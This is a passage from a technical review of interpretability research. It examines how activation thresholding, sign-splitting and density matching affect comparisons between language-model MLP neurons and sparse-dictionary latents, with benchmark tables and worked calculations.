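Ye and colleagues write in the main text that they kept the $k$ largest activations, but according to their appendix they ranked neurons by absolute value. They also counted a neuron as active only if its activation was above zero. In the example, the −9 would take up one of the two places without counting as active. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that large positive and large negative activations are about equally common in gated neurons. If that is true of the gated models that Ye and colleagues tested, a $k$ of 10 produced only about five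 active neurons per token, half the density that $k$ suggests.

Sign-splitting avoids this problem by replacing each neuron with two units:

$$a_i^{+} = \max(a_i, 0), \qquad a_i^{-} = \max(-a_i, 0)$$

The −9 becomes an activation of 9 for the neuron's negative unit. Keeping the $k$ strongest of these $2n$ units selects the same activations as ranking by absolute value. The difference is that all of them now count, and an explainer receives the positive and negative examples separately.

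Shabalin and Piotrowski justify the split with the arithmetic of a gated neuron, $a = \sigma(g)\,u$, where $g = \mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ and $u = \mathbf{w}_{\text{up}} \cdot \mathbf{x}$. If $g$ is strongly negative, $\sigma(g)$ is close to zero, so nearly all large activations occur when $g$ is positive. There $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, which makes $a$ approximately $g \times u$, and the sign of the activation is the sign of $u$. The input direction to which the neuron is most sensitive is the gradient

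$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\, a \approx u\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}} + g\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}$$

When $g$ and $u$ are similar in size, this points along the sum $\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}$ for positive activations and along the difference $\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}$ for negative ones. In a sample of 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average direction at high activations roughly matched this prediction.

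Shabalin and Piotrowski add that the two directions, the sum and difference of $\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}$, are nearly orthogonal. This depends on the two vectors having similar lengths, because the dot product of the directions is $\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}\|^2$. They attribute it instead to $\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}$ being nearly orthogonal themselves. If the lengths are similar, a neuron's positive and negative activations depend on unrelated properties of the input. A neuron with one clear meaning per sign would then look polysemantic to anyone who reads the positive and negative examples together.

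Splitting also raises the matching $k$, because it doubles the number of units. For the Llama dictionary above, $k$ goes from about 5 to about 10. Each half of a neuron then fires on 0.034% of tokens, like the average latent, while the whole neuron fires on 0.069%. Interpreting a value of $k$ therefore requires knowing whether the units are whole neurons or halves.

### Comparing strengths across neurons and layers

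Top-k thresholding and a common cut-off both treat an activation of 5 as equally important in every neuron, but the scale of a gated neuron's activations is arbitrary. Multiplying a neuron's weights in $W_{\text{up}}$ by 10 and dividing its weights in $W_{\text{down}}$ by 10 would leave the model's output unchanged, but the neuron's activations would be ten times as large and top-k would select it much more often.

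What the neuron adds to the layer's output is the vector $a_i \mathbf{w}_i$, where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is its column of $W_{\text{down}}$. The length of this vector, $|a_i|\,\|\mathbf{w}_i\|$, doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale. Ye and colleagues therefore define a normalized version of top-k that multiplies each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector before selecting:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{a}} = \text{Top-}k(\mathbf{a} \odot \mathbf{s}), \qquad s_i = \|\mathbf{w}_i\|_2$$

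They also divide each $\mathbf{w}_i$ by its length, so the output doesn't change. SAEs usually have output vectors of length 1 already, so a latent's activation equals the size of its contribution.

The experiments may not have tested this formula, however. According to the appendix, the team applied the lengths only after selecting neurons, when converting activations back into the layer's output. If so, both versions kept the same neurons. The results fit this reading. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the selected neurons explained 16.0% of the variance in the layer's output with or without normalization, and in Llama 3.1 8B they explained 23.8% either way. Selecting different neurons would almost certainly have changed these figures. The finding that normalization makes little difference is therefore weak evidence about whether norm weighting would help.

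Quantile thresholding doesn't need such a correction because it depends only on the order of a neuron's activations, and multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change that order.

Norm weighting measures how much a neuron adds to its layer's output, but a large contribution can be irrelevant to the model's next-token prediction. Researchers who trace circuits (the chains of units behind a particular prediction) can instead rank neurons by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on that prediction. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that an influential circuit-tracing paper from Anthropic, by Ameisen and colleagues (2025), compared its dictionary only with neurons above an activation cut-off. That paper didn't report results from using neurons in place of latents in its gradient-based method. A neuron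 baseline can therefore look weak because of how researchers selected the neurons.

Scale can differ even more between layers than between neurons. In Qwen 3, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and the neurons' activations grow with it, because the model has no normalization step after its MLP blocks. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the smallest activation that top-k thresholding keeps in each layer rises about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones.

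A single cut-off for the whole model would give very different densities in layers whose activations differ in scale. On the Laplace curve from the previous section, a density of 1% requires a cut-off of 4.6 times the layer's average absolute activation. In a layer with activations ten times as large, the same cut-off is only 0.46 times the average, and the density is 63%. In a layer with activations ten times smaller, the neurons would practically never fire. Cut-offs therefore have to be set at least separately for each layer, which top-k does automatically.

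### Binarizing

After any of these steps, a researcher can replace the remaining activations by 1:

$$b_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tilde{a}_{i,t} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Binarizing removes the remaining differences in scale without changing the density, so an active neuron and an active latent have the same value in any later test. In detection and fuzzing, the judge gives yes-or-no answers anyway, so binarizing matters mainly for simulation, for the explainer's input, and for comparisons with labelled concepts.

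The obvious cost is that strong and weak activations become indistinguishable. For latents, as Paulo and colleagues argue, this loses little. The same is true of a neuron, but only after a strict cut-off. If a unit fires with probability $p$, and its activations have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ when it does, then the share of its variance that the binary version captures is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,m^2}{(1-p)\,m^2 + s^2}$$

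Under a Laplace distribution, absolute activations above a cut-off $t$ have a mean of $t + b$ and a standard deviation of $b$, where $b$ is the mean absolute activation before thresholding. The binary version captures 99% of the variance with a cut-off at $8.5b$ (a density of 0.02%) and 72% with a cut-off at $b$ (a density of 37%). Without a cut-off, the neuron is always active, so the binary version captures none of the variance.

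A latent may lose more than a neuron when its activations are made binary. If the distribution of its activations starts near zero and falls off exponentially, their mean and standard deviation are equal, and the binary version captures only about half of the variance. A neuron's activations that pass a strict threshold are all far from zero, so they are relatively similar in size.

### Cut-offs in vision and protein models

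Researchers used quantile thresholding to test whether neurons are meaningful well before they trained sparse dictionaries on language models. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, studied image-recognition networks, in which each unit produces a map of activations across the image. For each unit $j$, they chose a cut-off $T_j$ with

$$P(a_j > T_j) = 0.005$$

over all positions in all images, so every unit was active on 0.5% of positions. They then compared the active region with areas that people had labelled with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and parts of objects. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them:

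$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\text{active} \cap \text{labelled}|}{|\text{active} \cup \text{labelled}|}$$

A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts with a detector. This threshold seems low, but Bau and colleagues report that other values changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

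They used this score to test whether the units are more interpretable than other directions in the layer's activation space. Earlier researchers had concluded that they aren't. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, trained to recognise places, and rotated the axes at random. A rotation loses no information, since a network that undoes it would make the same predictions. But the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. Each rotated axis also had its own cut-off at the top 0.5%, so rarer firing can't explain the original units' advantage. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, again concluded that interpretability depends on the choice of axes.

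This controls for density more cleanly than the experiments with random directions in language models, which matched only the average density. But it compares neurons with random directions, and a learned dictionary might find better directions than both.

Using the same density for every unit also limits which concepts a unit can match. If a unit is active on 0.5% of pixels, its IoU with a concept can't exceed the smaller of the shares of pixels they cover divided by the larger. An IoU of 0.04 is therefore possible only if the concept covers between 0.02% and 12.5% of pixels, though the exact limits differ somewhat because the researchers left out images without labels of the relevant type. A perfect detector for a rarer or more common concept would fail because of the cut-off.

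In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) tried several cut-offs instead of fixing the density. They studied ESM-2-8M, a small protein language model whose tokens are amino acids. For each of its six layers, they trained an SAE with 10,240 latents on the layer's 320-dimensional activation vector. Their "neurons" are the 320 coordinates of that vector, not MLP neurons.

They scaled all units to a range from 0 to 1, dividing each latent by its maximum and rescaling each coordinate using its minimum and maximum. They then binarized every unit at cut-offs of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and compared the results with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. For each pair of unit and concept, they kept the cut-off with the highest F1 score, which combines precision (the share of active amino acids that belong to the concept) and recall (how much of the concept the active amino acids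 cover). A match required an F1 above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

| Units | Units per layer | Units with a match, best layer | Different concepts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
| Coordinates | 320 | 46 | 15 |

The raw counts differ by a factor of 55, but there are 32 times as many latents as coordinates. The gap is much smaller as a share of all units, with matches for 25% of the latents and 14% of the coordinates. The latents' wider range of concepts is more impressive, although a larger set of units has more chances to cover different concepts.

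The shared list of cut-offs doesn't produce similar densities either. A coordinate with values spread symmetrically around zero has its zero point at about 0.5 after scaling, so cut-offs of 0 and 0.15 leave it active almost everywhere, and a cut-off of 0.5 leaves it active half the time. If its values followed a Laplace distribution, and the 50,000 proteins in the sample averaged 300 amino acids each, its density would be about 2% at a cut-off of 0.6 and 0.003% at 0.8, and the list has no cut-off between those two. A latent is zero most of the time, so even a cut-off of 0 leaves it sparse, and the higher cut-offs are useful refinements. The coordinates also were not split by sign, so a concept that makes a coordinate strongly negative could not produce a match.

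The definition of recall also favored units that fire rarely. One latent fires on two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a protein section that is hundreds of amino acids long. It never fires elsewhere in the test set, but it covers only 1.1% of the amino acids in those domains, which would give an F1 of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the unit fired anywhere inside it, which raised the recall to 100%. This is reasonable if the latent marks a specific site within the domain. But under the IoU rule in *Network Dissection*, the same latent would score 0.011 and fail.

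Matching units to complex known concepts can distinguish trained models from random ones, so it gives better evidence than scoring written explanations that a unit reflects something the model has learned. When Simon and Zou shuffled the protein model's weights and trained new SAEs on it, none of the latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept, though hundreds responded to a single type of amino acid. In the language-model experiments by Heap and colleagues, fuzzing scores often failed to separate trained models from random ones. But InterPLM compared neurons and latents without equalizing their firing density or number, so we can't tell from its counts how much of the latents' lead comes from better directions.

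## Studies in which thresholded neurons still score well below latents

Paulo and colleagues scored top-k neurons with the same pipeline they used for latents. Keeping fewer neurons per token raised the neurons' scores slightly in one model and hardly at all in another, and in both models the neurons still scored far below the latents.

### Scores of top-k neurons

The team used Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each unit, the explainer again received 40 excerpts and the judge received 200, all from the same 10 million tokens. For the neurons, they set $k$ to 256 or 32. The table gives the medians, with the middle half of the scores in brackets.

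| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 131k latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| Gemma, 16k latents | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
| Gemma, top 32 neurons | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |
| Gemma, top 256 neurons | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) |
| Llama, 262k latents | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 0.83 (0.68–0.85) |
| Llama, 262k latents, MLP output | 0.79 (0.69–0.86) | 0.79 (0.64–0.85) |
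| Llama, top 32 neurons | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 (0.50–0.59) |
| Llama, top 256 neurons | 0.54 (0.49–0.60) | 0.53 (0.50–0.57) |

Shuffled explanations score 0.51 on both tests, so most of the Llama neurons are barely above chance. They score no better than the random directions tested in Gemma. The Gemma neurons score clearly better, and their scores overlap with those of the latents. On fuzzing, a quarter of the top-32 neurons score above 0.70, while a quarter of the 131k latents score below 0.67.

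The next table shows how far the median neuron scores below the median latent at each value of $k$, and what share of that gap closes when sparsity increases from $k = 256$ to $k = 32$.

| Latents compared with neurons | Fuzzing gap | Share closed | Detection gap | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 131k | 0.17 → 0.14 | 18% | 0.17 → 0.15 | 12% |
| Gemma, 16k | 0.14 → 0.11 | 21% | 0.13 → 0.11 | 15% |
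| Llama, 262k | 0.27 → 0.26 | 4% | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama, 262k, MLP output | 0.25 → 0.24 | 4% | 0.26 → 0.26 | 0% |

These percentages are rough because the medians have only two decimal places, so a gain of 0.03 could be anything from 0.02 to 0.04. The Llama gain on fuzzing could be due to rounding.

In Gemma, the higher-scoring neurons improved most. The upper quartile of fuzzing scores rose from 0.65 to 0.70, while the lower quartile rose only from 0.53 to 0.54. We would expect this if some neurons have a clear meaning when they fire strongly and others have none at any strength.

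Other choices in the pipeline affect scores less than the choice between neurons and latents. When Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer 10 examples of a latent instead of 40, the medians fell by 0.03 on both tests. Using Llama 3.1 8B as the judge instead of the 70B model lowered scores by 0.06 on fuzzing and 0.04 on detection. The smallest gap between latents and top-32 neurons is larger, at 0.11. However, the team made these checks on latents, and neurons may be more sensitive to some of the choices. For example, the number of examples matters a great deal if only one in ten shows what a neuron responds to.

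The abstract of the paper's first version, from October 2024, reported that latents are much more interpretable than neurons, even when the neurons are sparsified with top-k. Paulo and colleagues left this out of the abstract of the 2025 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML. The result is still in the main text, and the scores are in an appendix.

### How closely the densities match

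Each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons in both models, so the average neuron fires on 1.8% of tokens when $k$ is 256 and on 0.22% when $k$ is 32. The average latent in the 131k dictionary for Gemma fires on only 0.02% to 0.05% of tokens. In the Llama dictionaries, fewer than 60 of the 262,000 latents are active on a token, so the average latent fires on less than 0.023% of tokens. Even when $k$ is 32, the average neuron therefore fires about four to ten times as often as the average latent in Gemma and at least about ten times as often as the average latent in Llama. To match the latents' densities, $k$ would have to be between 3 and 7 in Gemma and about 3 or less in Llama.

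The 16k dictionary for Gemma is much closer to the neurons in density. It has roughly as many latents as the layer has neurons, and 32 to 73 of them are active on a token, depending on the layer. The average latent's density is therefore 0.2% to 0.45%, about the same as a top-32 neuron's or somewhat higher. The latents still score 0.11 higher on both fuzzing and detection. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that latents have an advantage apart from firing rarely, although only the average densities match.

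Lowering $k$ from 256 to 32 is an eightfold reduction, and a second eightfold reduction would bring it to 4, within the matching range. If the second reduction raised the scores as much as the first did, the Gemma neurons would reach 0.65 on fuzzing and 0.61 on detection, still 0.11 and 0.13 below the latents from the 131k dictionary. In Llama, the gaps would hardly change.

The gains from thresholding need not be so regular. The invented neuron in the section on firing density responds to one concept amid weak noise, and lowering its density from 2% to 0.2% raised the detection score of a perfect description from 0.57 to 1.00. The median score of Gemma's neurons rose by 0.02 over almost the same range of densities. Few of them can have resembled the invented neuron, unless the concepts they clearly respond to are much rarer. Top-k thresholding may also have left in some noise that a quantile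 cut-off would have removed.

The table also has no row for unthresholded neurons, which have almost no non-activating excerpts to test on. Without that row, nobody can calculate what share of the latents' original advantage came from density.

The table gives an upper limit for the effect of reducing $k$ to 32. If untouched neurons would have scored 0.51, the same as shuffled explanations, then the original fuzzing gap between the 131k latents and the Gemma neurons was 0.25, and sparsifying closed 0.11 of it, or 44%. The same calculation gives 35% on detection. For Llama's residual-stream latents, it gives 13% on fuzzing and 6% on detection. All four shares are smaller if untouched neurons would have scored better than chance. These limits don't apply to full density matching, because a stricter cut-off could close more of the gap.

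The gaps between the neurons and the larger dictionaries' latents are probably slightly overstated, because random non-activating examples are easier to reject for units that fire more rarely. The comparison with the 16k dictionary should be less affected, because its latents fire about as often as the neurons. Newer versions of EleutherAI's *Delphi* (2024), the software library released with the paper, can search for non-activating excerpts that resemble the activating ones. Repeating the neuron comparison with such excerpts would show how much of the latents' lead depends on easy non-activating examples.

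### Differences in layer position and sign

The neurons and latents in this comparison don't always come from the same part of the model. The 131k dictionary for Gemma and one of the Llama dictionaries reconstruct the residual stream, while neurons belong to a single MLP. The Llama dictionary trained on MLP output is a closer match to the neurons. Its latents score 0.02 lower on fuzzing and 0.04 lower on detection than the residual-stream latents, so the difference in position explains only a small part of the gap between neurons and latents in Llama.

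The treatment of negative activations could matter more. Paulo and colleagues say only that they kept the "most activated" neurons on each token, which could mean those with the largest values or the largest absolute values, and the *Delphi* documentation doesn't specify which. If they ranked neurons by value, they tested only each neuron's positive activations. If they ranked by absolute value and kept both signs together, the explainer would have received a mixture of texts with positive and negative activations, which may have nothing in common.

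A short calculation shows how much such a mixture could cost. Let $h$ be the share of activating excerpts that the judge correctly accepts, and $f$ the share of non-activating excerpts that it wrongly accepts. With equal numbers of both, the detection score is

$$S = \frac{h + (1 - f)}{2}$$

Now suppose that half of the activating excerpts are positive and half are negative, and that the explanation covers only one sign. The judge accepts excerpts of the other sign no more often than non-activating ones, so $h$ falls to $(h+f)/2$, and the score becomes

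$$S' = \frac{\tfrac{h+f}{2} + (1-f)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(S - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The unit's lead over guessing is cut in half. The same argument works for fuzzing, with marked tokens in place of whole excerpts.

If each half of a Gemma neuron were as interpretable as a latent in the 16k dictionary, mixing the signs would lower the scores from 0.73 and 0.70 to about 0.62 and 0.60. The top-32 neurons actually scored 0.62 and 0.59. The match may well be a coincidence, but mixed signs could account for the whole density-matched gap in Gemma. They couldn't in Llama, where halving the lead of the MLP latents gives about 0.65 on both tests, while the neurons scored 0.55 and 0.53.

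A neuron that scores low on these tests may still have an effect that is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues developed another test, intervention scoring, for such units. They strengthen a latent while the model is writing, then measure how much more likely another language model finds the explanation after reading the altered text. Any strong enough intervention can make the model repeat a few words, so they compare only interventions that change its predictions by the same amount. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, trained latents scored higher than random directions, and latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test than those with high ones. The team didn't run the test on neurons, so some neurons that scored near chance might be easier to explain by what they make the model write.

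### Interpretability and fidelity to the model

A stricter cut-off leaves fewer neurons active but removes activations that the model used, a loss that the comparison has so far ignored. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues measured both effects. They trained cross-layer transcoders of several sizes on a small 18-layer language model. Each latent in these dictionaries reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. For the neuron baseline, they set every neuron below an activation cut-off to zero, left the others unchanged, and repeated this with different cut-offs.

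Ameisen and colleagues tested interpretability partly with a sort eval, in which Claude saw examples of text that activates each of two units and then assigned a new text to one of them. Guessing gives 50%, and the test requires no written explanations. Neurons became more interpretable as the cut-off rose, and roughly matched the latents when it was high enough. Ameisen and colleagues thus found more benefit from thresholding than Paulo and colleagues did, at least at high cut-offs.

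Without a cut-off, neurons reproduce the MLP output perfectly, since the model uses them to compute it, but the reconstruction gets worse as the cut-off sets more of them to zero. To measure the effect on predictions, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP outputs throughout the model with reconstructions and checked how often its most likely next token stayed the same. With their largest dictionary, of about 10 million latents, the token stayed the same on half of a varied set of prompts. Neurons with a cut-off strict enough to make them about as interpretable as latents preserved fewer predictions.

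On this evidence, neurons can be as easy to interpret as latents or as faithful to the model, but not both. However, the comparison somewhat disadvantages neurons. Training adjusted the dictionary's latents so that a few of them would reproduce the MLP output, but the neurons were not adjusted after most of them were set to zero. Setting a neuron to zero also removes its average contribution, which the layers above may rely on. Replacing weak activations with the neuron's average would be a gentler baseline that keeps just as few neurons active.

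### Tests without written explanations

Fuzzing and detection can give a unit a low score merely because the explainer missed its pattern, and the sort eval avoids this problem. It could especially affect neurons with two or three distinct meanings, since the explainer has to find them all and fit them into a short description. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) presents another test that doesn't rely on explanations. The paper applies it only to latents, but it would also be well suited to comparing them with neurons.

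In the intruder detection test, the judge sees five excerpts of 32 tokens. Four activate the unit, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this unit. The judge has to pick out the intruder, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. The four activating excerpts all come from the same decile of the unit's activations, so strong and weak activity can be scored separately. As in fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the intruder has about as many marks as the other excerpts.

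Paulo and Belrose tried intruder detection on SAEs for four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. On a sample of 56 latents, people found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the excerpts came from the highest deciles. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, but tended to be lower.

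People's scores on this test correlated less well with the older methods, at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. The sample is small and comes from one model, but it suggests that the detection results in the neuron comparison should get less weight than the fuzzing results.

Intruder detection would also treat a neuron with two meanings quite differently from one with none. Suppose both meanings are equally common and the judge recognises each perfectly. The four activating excerpts all share a meaning one time in eight, and the intruder is then obvious. They split two and two in three cases out of eight, and the intruder is again the only excerpt without a partner. In the remaining half of cases they split three to one, so two excerpts look out of place and the judge has to guess between them. The expected score is

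$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{3}{8} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = 0.75$$

A neuron that responds to unrelated text would score about 0.2. On fuzzing or detection, both neurons could score near chance if the explainer failed to find the two meanings.

Scoring each decile separately would also help with choosing the cut-off. Even for latents, accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower in the weakest decile than in the strongest. Paulo and Belrose also asked Llama 3.1 70B to pick out an excerpt from a latent's weakest decile when it was mixed with four from the strongest. It succeeded 51% of the time, so a latent's weak activations often fall on recognisably different text from its strong ones. Neurons probably vary at least as much, and running the test on successive ranges of their activations would show how strongly a neuron has to fire before its examples have something in common.

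## A study in which thresholded neurons nearly match latents, and why the results differ

Ye and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion from Paulo and colleagues. They kept only the ten strongest neurons on each token, and those neurons scored within 0.01 of latents on a standard test of written explanations. One of their models was Llama 3.1 8B, on which Paulo and colleagues had found that thresholded neurons scored barely above chance.

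The "key-value memories" in their title refer to an older description of an MLP block. Each neuron has a key, the input pattern that activates it, and a value, the vector it then adds to the block's output. A transcoder latent has the same two parts. Ye and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should check how interpretable a model's own keys and values are before training new ones.

### The benchmark scores

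The team tested every layer of five models: Llama 3.1 8B, the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, and the much smaller Pythia-70M and GPT-2. They used a suite of eight tests for sparse dictionaries that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) published as *SAEBench*. All the SAEs reconstruct the output of an MLP block, so neurons and latents describe the same part of the model. The dictionaries have about 16,000 latents per layer for Gemma and 32,000 for Llama. These are the autointerp scores for the two middle layers that the paper reports in detail:

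| Units | Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.790 | not tested |
| Top 10 neurons | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.656 |

Thresholding shrinks the gap between neurons and SAE latents from 0.072 to 0.010 in Gemma and from 0.066 to 0.010 in Llama, a reduction of about 85% in each model. It shrinks the gap between Gemma's neurons and the transcoder by 78%.

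Ye and colleagues report very wide margins around these scores, about ±0.27 for the latents and the top-10 neurons, and describe them as two standard errors. Taken literally, margins of that size would make every difference in the table meaningless. However, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the same test five times with different random seeds on one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, and the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.004. The margins probably show how much single units differ from each other. Half of 0.274 is 0.137, and if single units have that standard deviation, the average of 1,000 units (the benchmark's default sample) has a standard error of

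$$\frac{0.137}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.004$$

which agrees with Chanin's measurement.

Chanin calculates that two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. The gains from thresholding, 0.062 and 0.056, are well above that. The remaining gap of 0.010 is below it, although the latents did better than the neurons in both models. In Gemma, thresholding may have closed between about two thirds and all of the original gap.

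The gain doesn't appear in every model. Ye and colleagues also tested neurons in seven Pythia models of increasing size:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Mean density of top 10 | All neurons | Top 10 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2,048 | 0.49% | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | 0.33% | 0.734 | 0.731 |
| Pythia-410M | 4,096 | 0.24% | 0.708 | 0.716 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 0.12% | 0.714 | 0.712 |
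| Pythia-2.8B | 10,240 | 0.10% | 0.707 | 0.704 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16,384 | 0.06% | 0.702 | 0.701 |
| Pythia-12B | 20,480 | 0.05% | 0.693 | 0.698 |

Only the smallest model improves by more than 0.016. In the four largest, the top-10 neurons fire about as rarely as Gemma's or more rarely, but their scores don't change. This is good evidence that rarity alone doesn't raise a neuron's score on this test. Pythia's neurons are ungated, so they are positive less often and thresholding removes less. But this can't fully explain the result, because they still score only about 0.70 after thresholding. Their strongest activations seem to be harder to describe than those of Gemma's and Llama's neurons. The paper has no latents for comparison in the six larger models.

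### How the benchmark scores an explanation

The autointerp test in SAEBench is a version of detection. The explainer model receives the texts on which a unit fires most strongly, plus others sampled in proportion to the unit's activation. The judge model then receives the explanation and 14 new texts.

According to Ye and colleagues, exactly two of the 14 texts are active. The appendix by Karvonen and colleagues instead lists ten random texts, two with maximum activation and two drawn in proportion to activation, which makes four active texts. A judge that always answers "inactive" would get 12 of 14 right (0.857) with two active texts and 10 of 14 (0.714) with four. Four is much more likely, because if there were only two, every score in the tables above would be lower than that judge's, as would the 0.839 that Chanin measured for a well-known public dictionary.

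With four active texts, the useful part of the scale starts at about 0.714. Gemma's SAE latents score 0.068 above that level, its top-10 neurons score 0.058 above it, and its unthresholded neurons score slightly below it. After thresholding, six of the seven Pythia models stay within about 0.02 of it. Scores can fall below it when a misleading explanation makes the judge accept random texts, which probably happened with the random weights.

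The random-weight neurons were not thresholded, so we don't know whether keeping only the top ten would have raised their scores too. That control would help show whether the gain in Gemma and Llama depends on anything the models learned. Even with that control, direct comparisons between models would need caution. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) warn against them in the blog post that announced *SAEBench*, because most of the tests are meant for comparing dictionaries trained on the same model.

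Neither paper explains how the benchmark labels a random text on which the unit fires. A gated neuron is positive on roughly half of all tokens, so without a threshold it fires on nearly every random text. If the benchmark counted those texts as active, a judge that marked only the four chosen texts as active would score 4 out of 14, or 0.29. The actual scores of 0.71 and 0.75 suggest that random texts usually count as inactive, even if the neuron fires weakly on them.

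If so, the test is very tolerant of weak noise. Consider again the invented neuron that activates at 10 on a concept covering 0.2% of tokens and at 1 on noise covering another 40%. With a perfect description, the judge recognises both of the strongest texts. Let $q$ be the chance that a text drawn in proportion to activation contains the concept, and $r$ the chance that a random text does, which is about 6% for texts of 32 tokens. The expected score is

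$$S = \frac{2 + 2q + 10(1-r)}{14}$$

The next table compares this score with the detection score that the same neuron gets under the method of Paulo and colleagues.

| Density after the cut-off | Detection, whole activation range | SAEBench autointerp |
|---|---|---|
| 40.2% (no cut-off) | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| 2% | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 0.4% | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 0.2% | 1.00 | 0.96 |

At a density of 2%, the neuron looks clearly interpretable on the benchmark, where the noise can affect only two of the 14 texts. It looks nearly uninterpretable under the other method, where half the texts are active ones and the noise accounts for most of those.

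### What keeping ten neurons costs

The other tests in the suite are less favourable to thresholded neurons.

| Test and model | SAE latents | All neurons | Top 10 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, Gemma 2 2B | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Explained variance, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Sparse probing, Gemma 2 2B | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 |
| Sparse probing, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.832 |
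| Spurious correlation removal, Gemma 2 2B | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Spurious correlation removal, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.219 | 0.048 | 0.030 |

Explained variance measures how well the active units reproduce the layer's output. The comparison favors the latents, because the Gemma dictionary uses about 100 latents per token and the top-10 setting uses only 10 neurons. Still, the neurons that reach an autointerp score of 0.772 leave most of the variance in the layer's output unexplained.

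In sparse probing, researchers train a simple classifier to recognise a labelled property, such as a text's language or a person's profession, from a few units. Unthresholded neurons do almost as well as latents. Thresholding lowers their accuracy by 0.059 in Gemma and 0.044 in Llama, more than the 0.035 that Chanin's calculation requires even for the noisiest version of this test. The top-10 neurons also do worse than unthresholded neurons in networks with random weights, which score 0.798 and 0.837. Some of a neuron's weak activity evidently carries information about these properties. The activity of an untrained network does too, presumably because different words still produce different activations.

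Ye and colleagues also varied $k$ in Gemma 2 2B and found that a larger $k$ helps probing and hurts autointerp scores, as in the tables above. They describe a larger $k$ as higher sparsity, but it keeps more neurons, so sparsity is lower.

Latents have their largest advantage on spurious correlation removal. The test starts with a classifier that should recognise a person's profession but has learned to rely on gender. Researchers then switch off the units most associated with gender and measure how much of the lost accuracy comes back. However, Chanin found that scores can fall as a dictionary trains, and recommends against using the test to evaluate SAEs. Ye and colleagues also found it unstable.

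Neurons did better than latents on absorption, which occurs when a latent for a general property, such as words that start with S, fails to fire on some of those words because a more specific latent fires instead. The SAEs scored 0.087 and 0.097, where lower is better, and the neurons scored zero. This result may be weaker than it seems, because the test relies on finding single units that account for a large part of the first-letter direction. If that information is spread across many neurons, such a unit may not exist.

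### What a human annotator found

One author also labeled 200 units from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, 50 for each method, without knowing which method each unit came from. For each unit, the author read the ten texts that activated it most strongly and decided whether it responded to a surface pattern (such as a particular word or punctuation mark), responded to a broader concept, or had no clear pattern.

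| Units | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 | 28% |
| Top 10 neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 | 36% |
| SAE latents | 6 | 9 | 35 | 30% |
| Transcoder latents | 16 | 11 | 23 | 54% |

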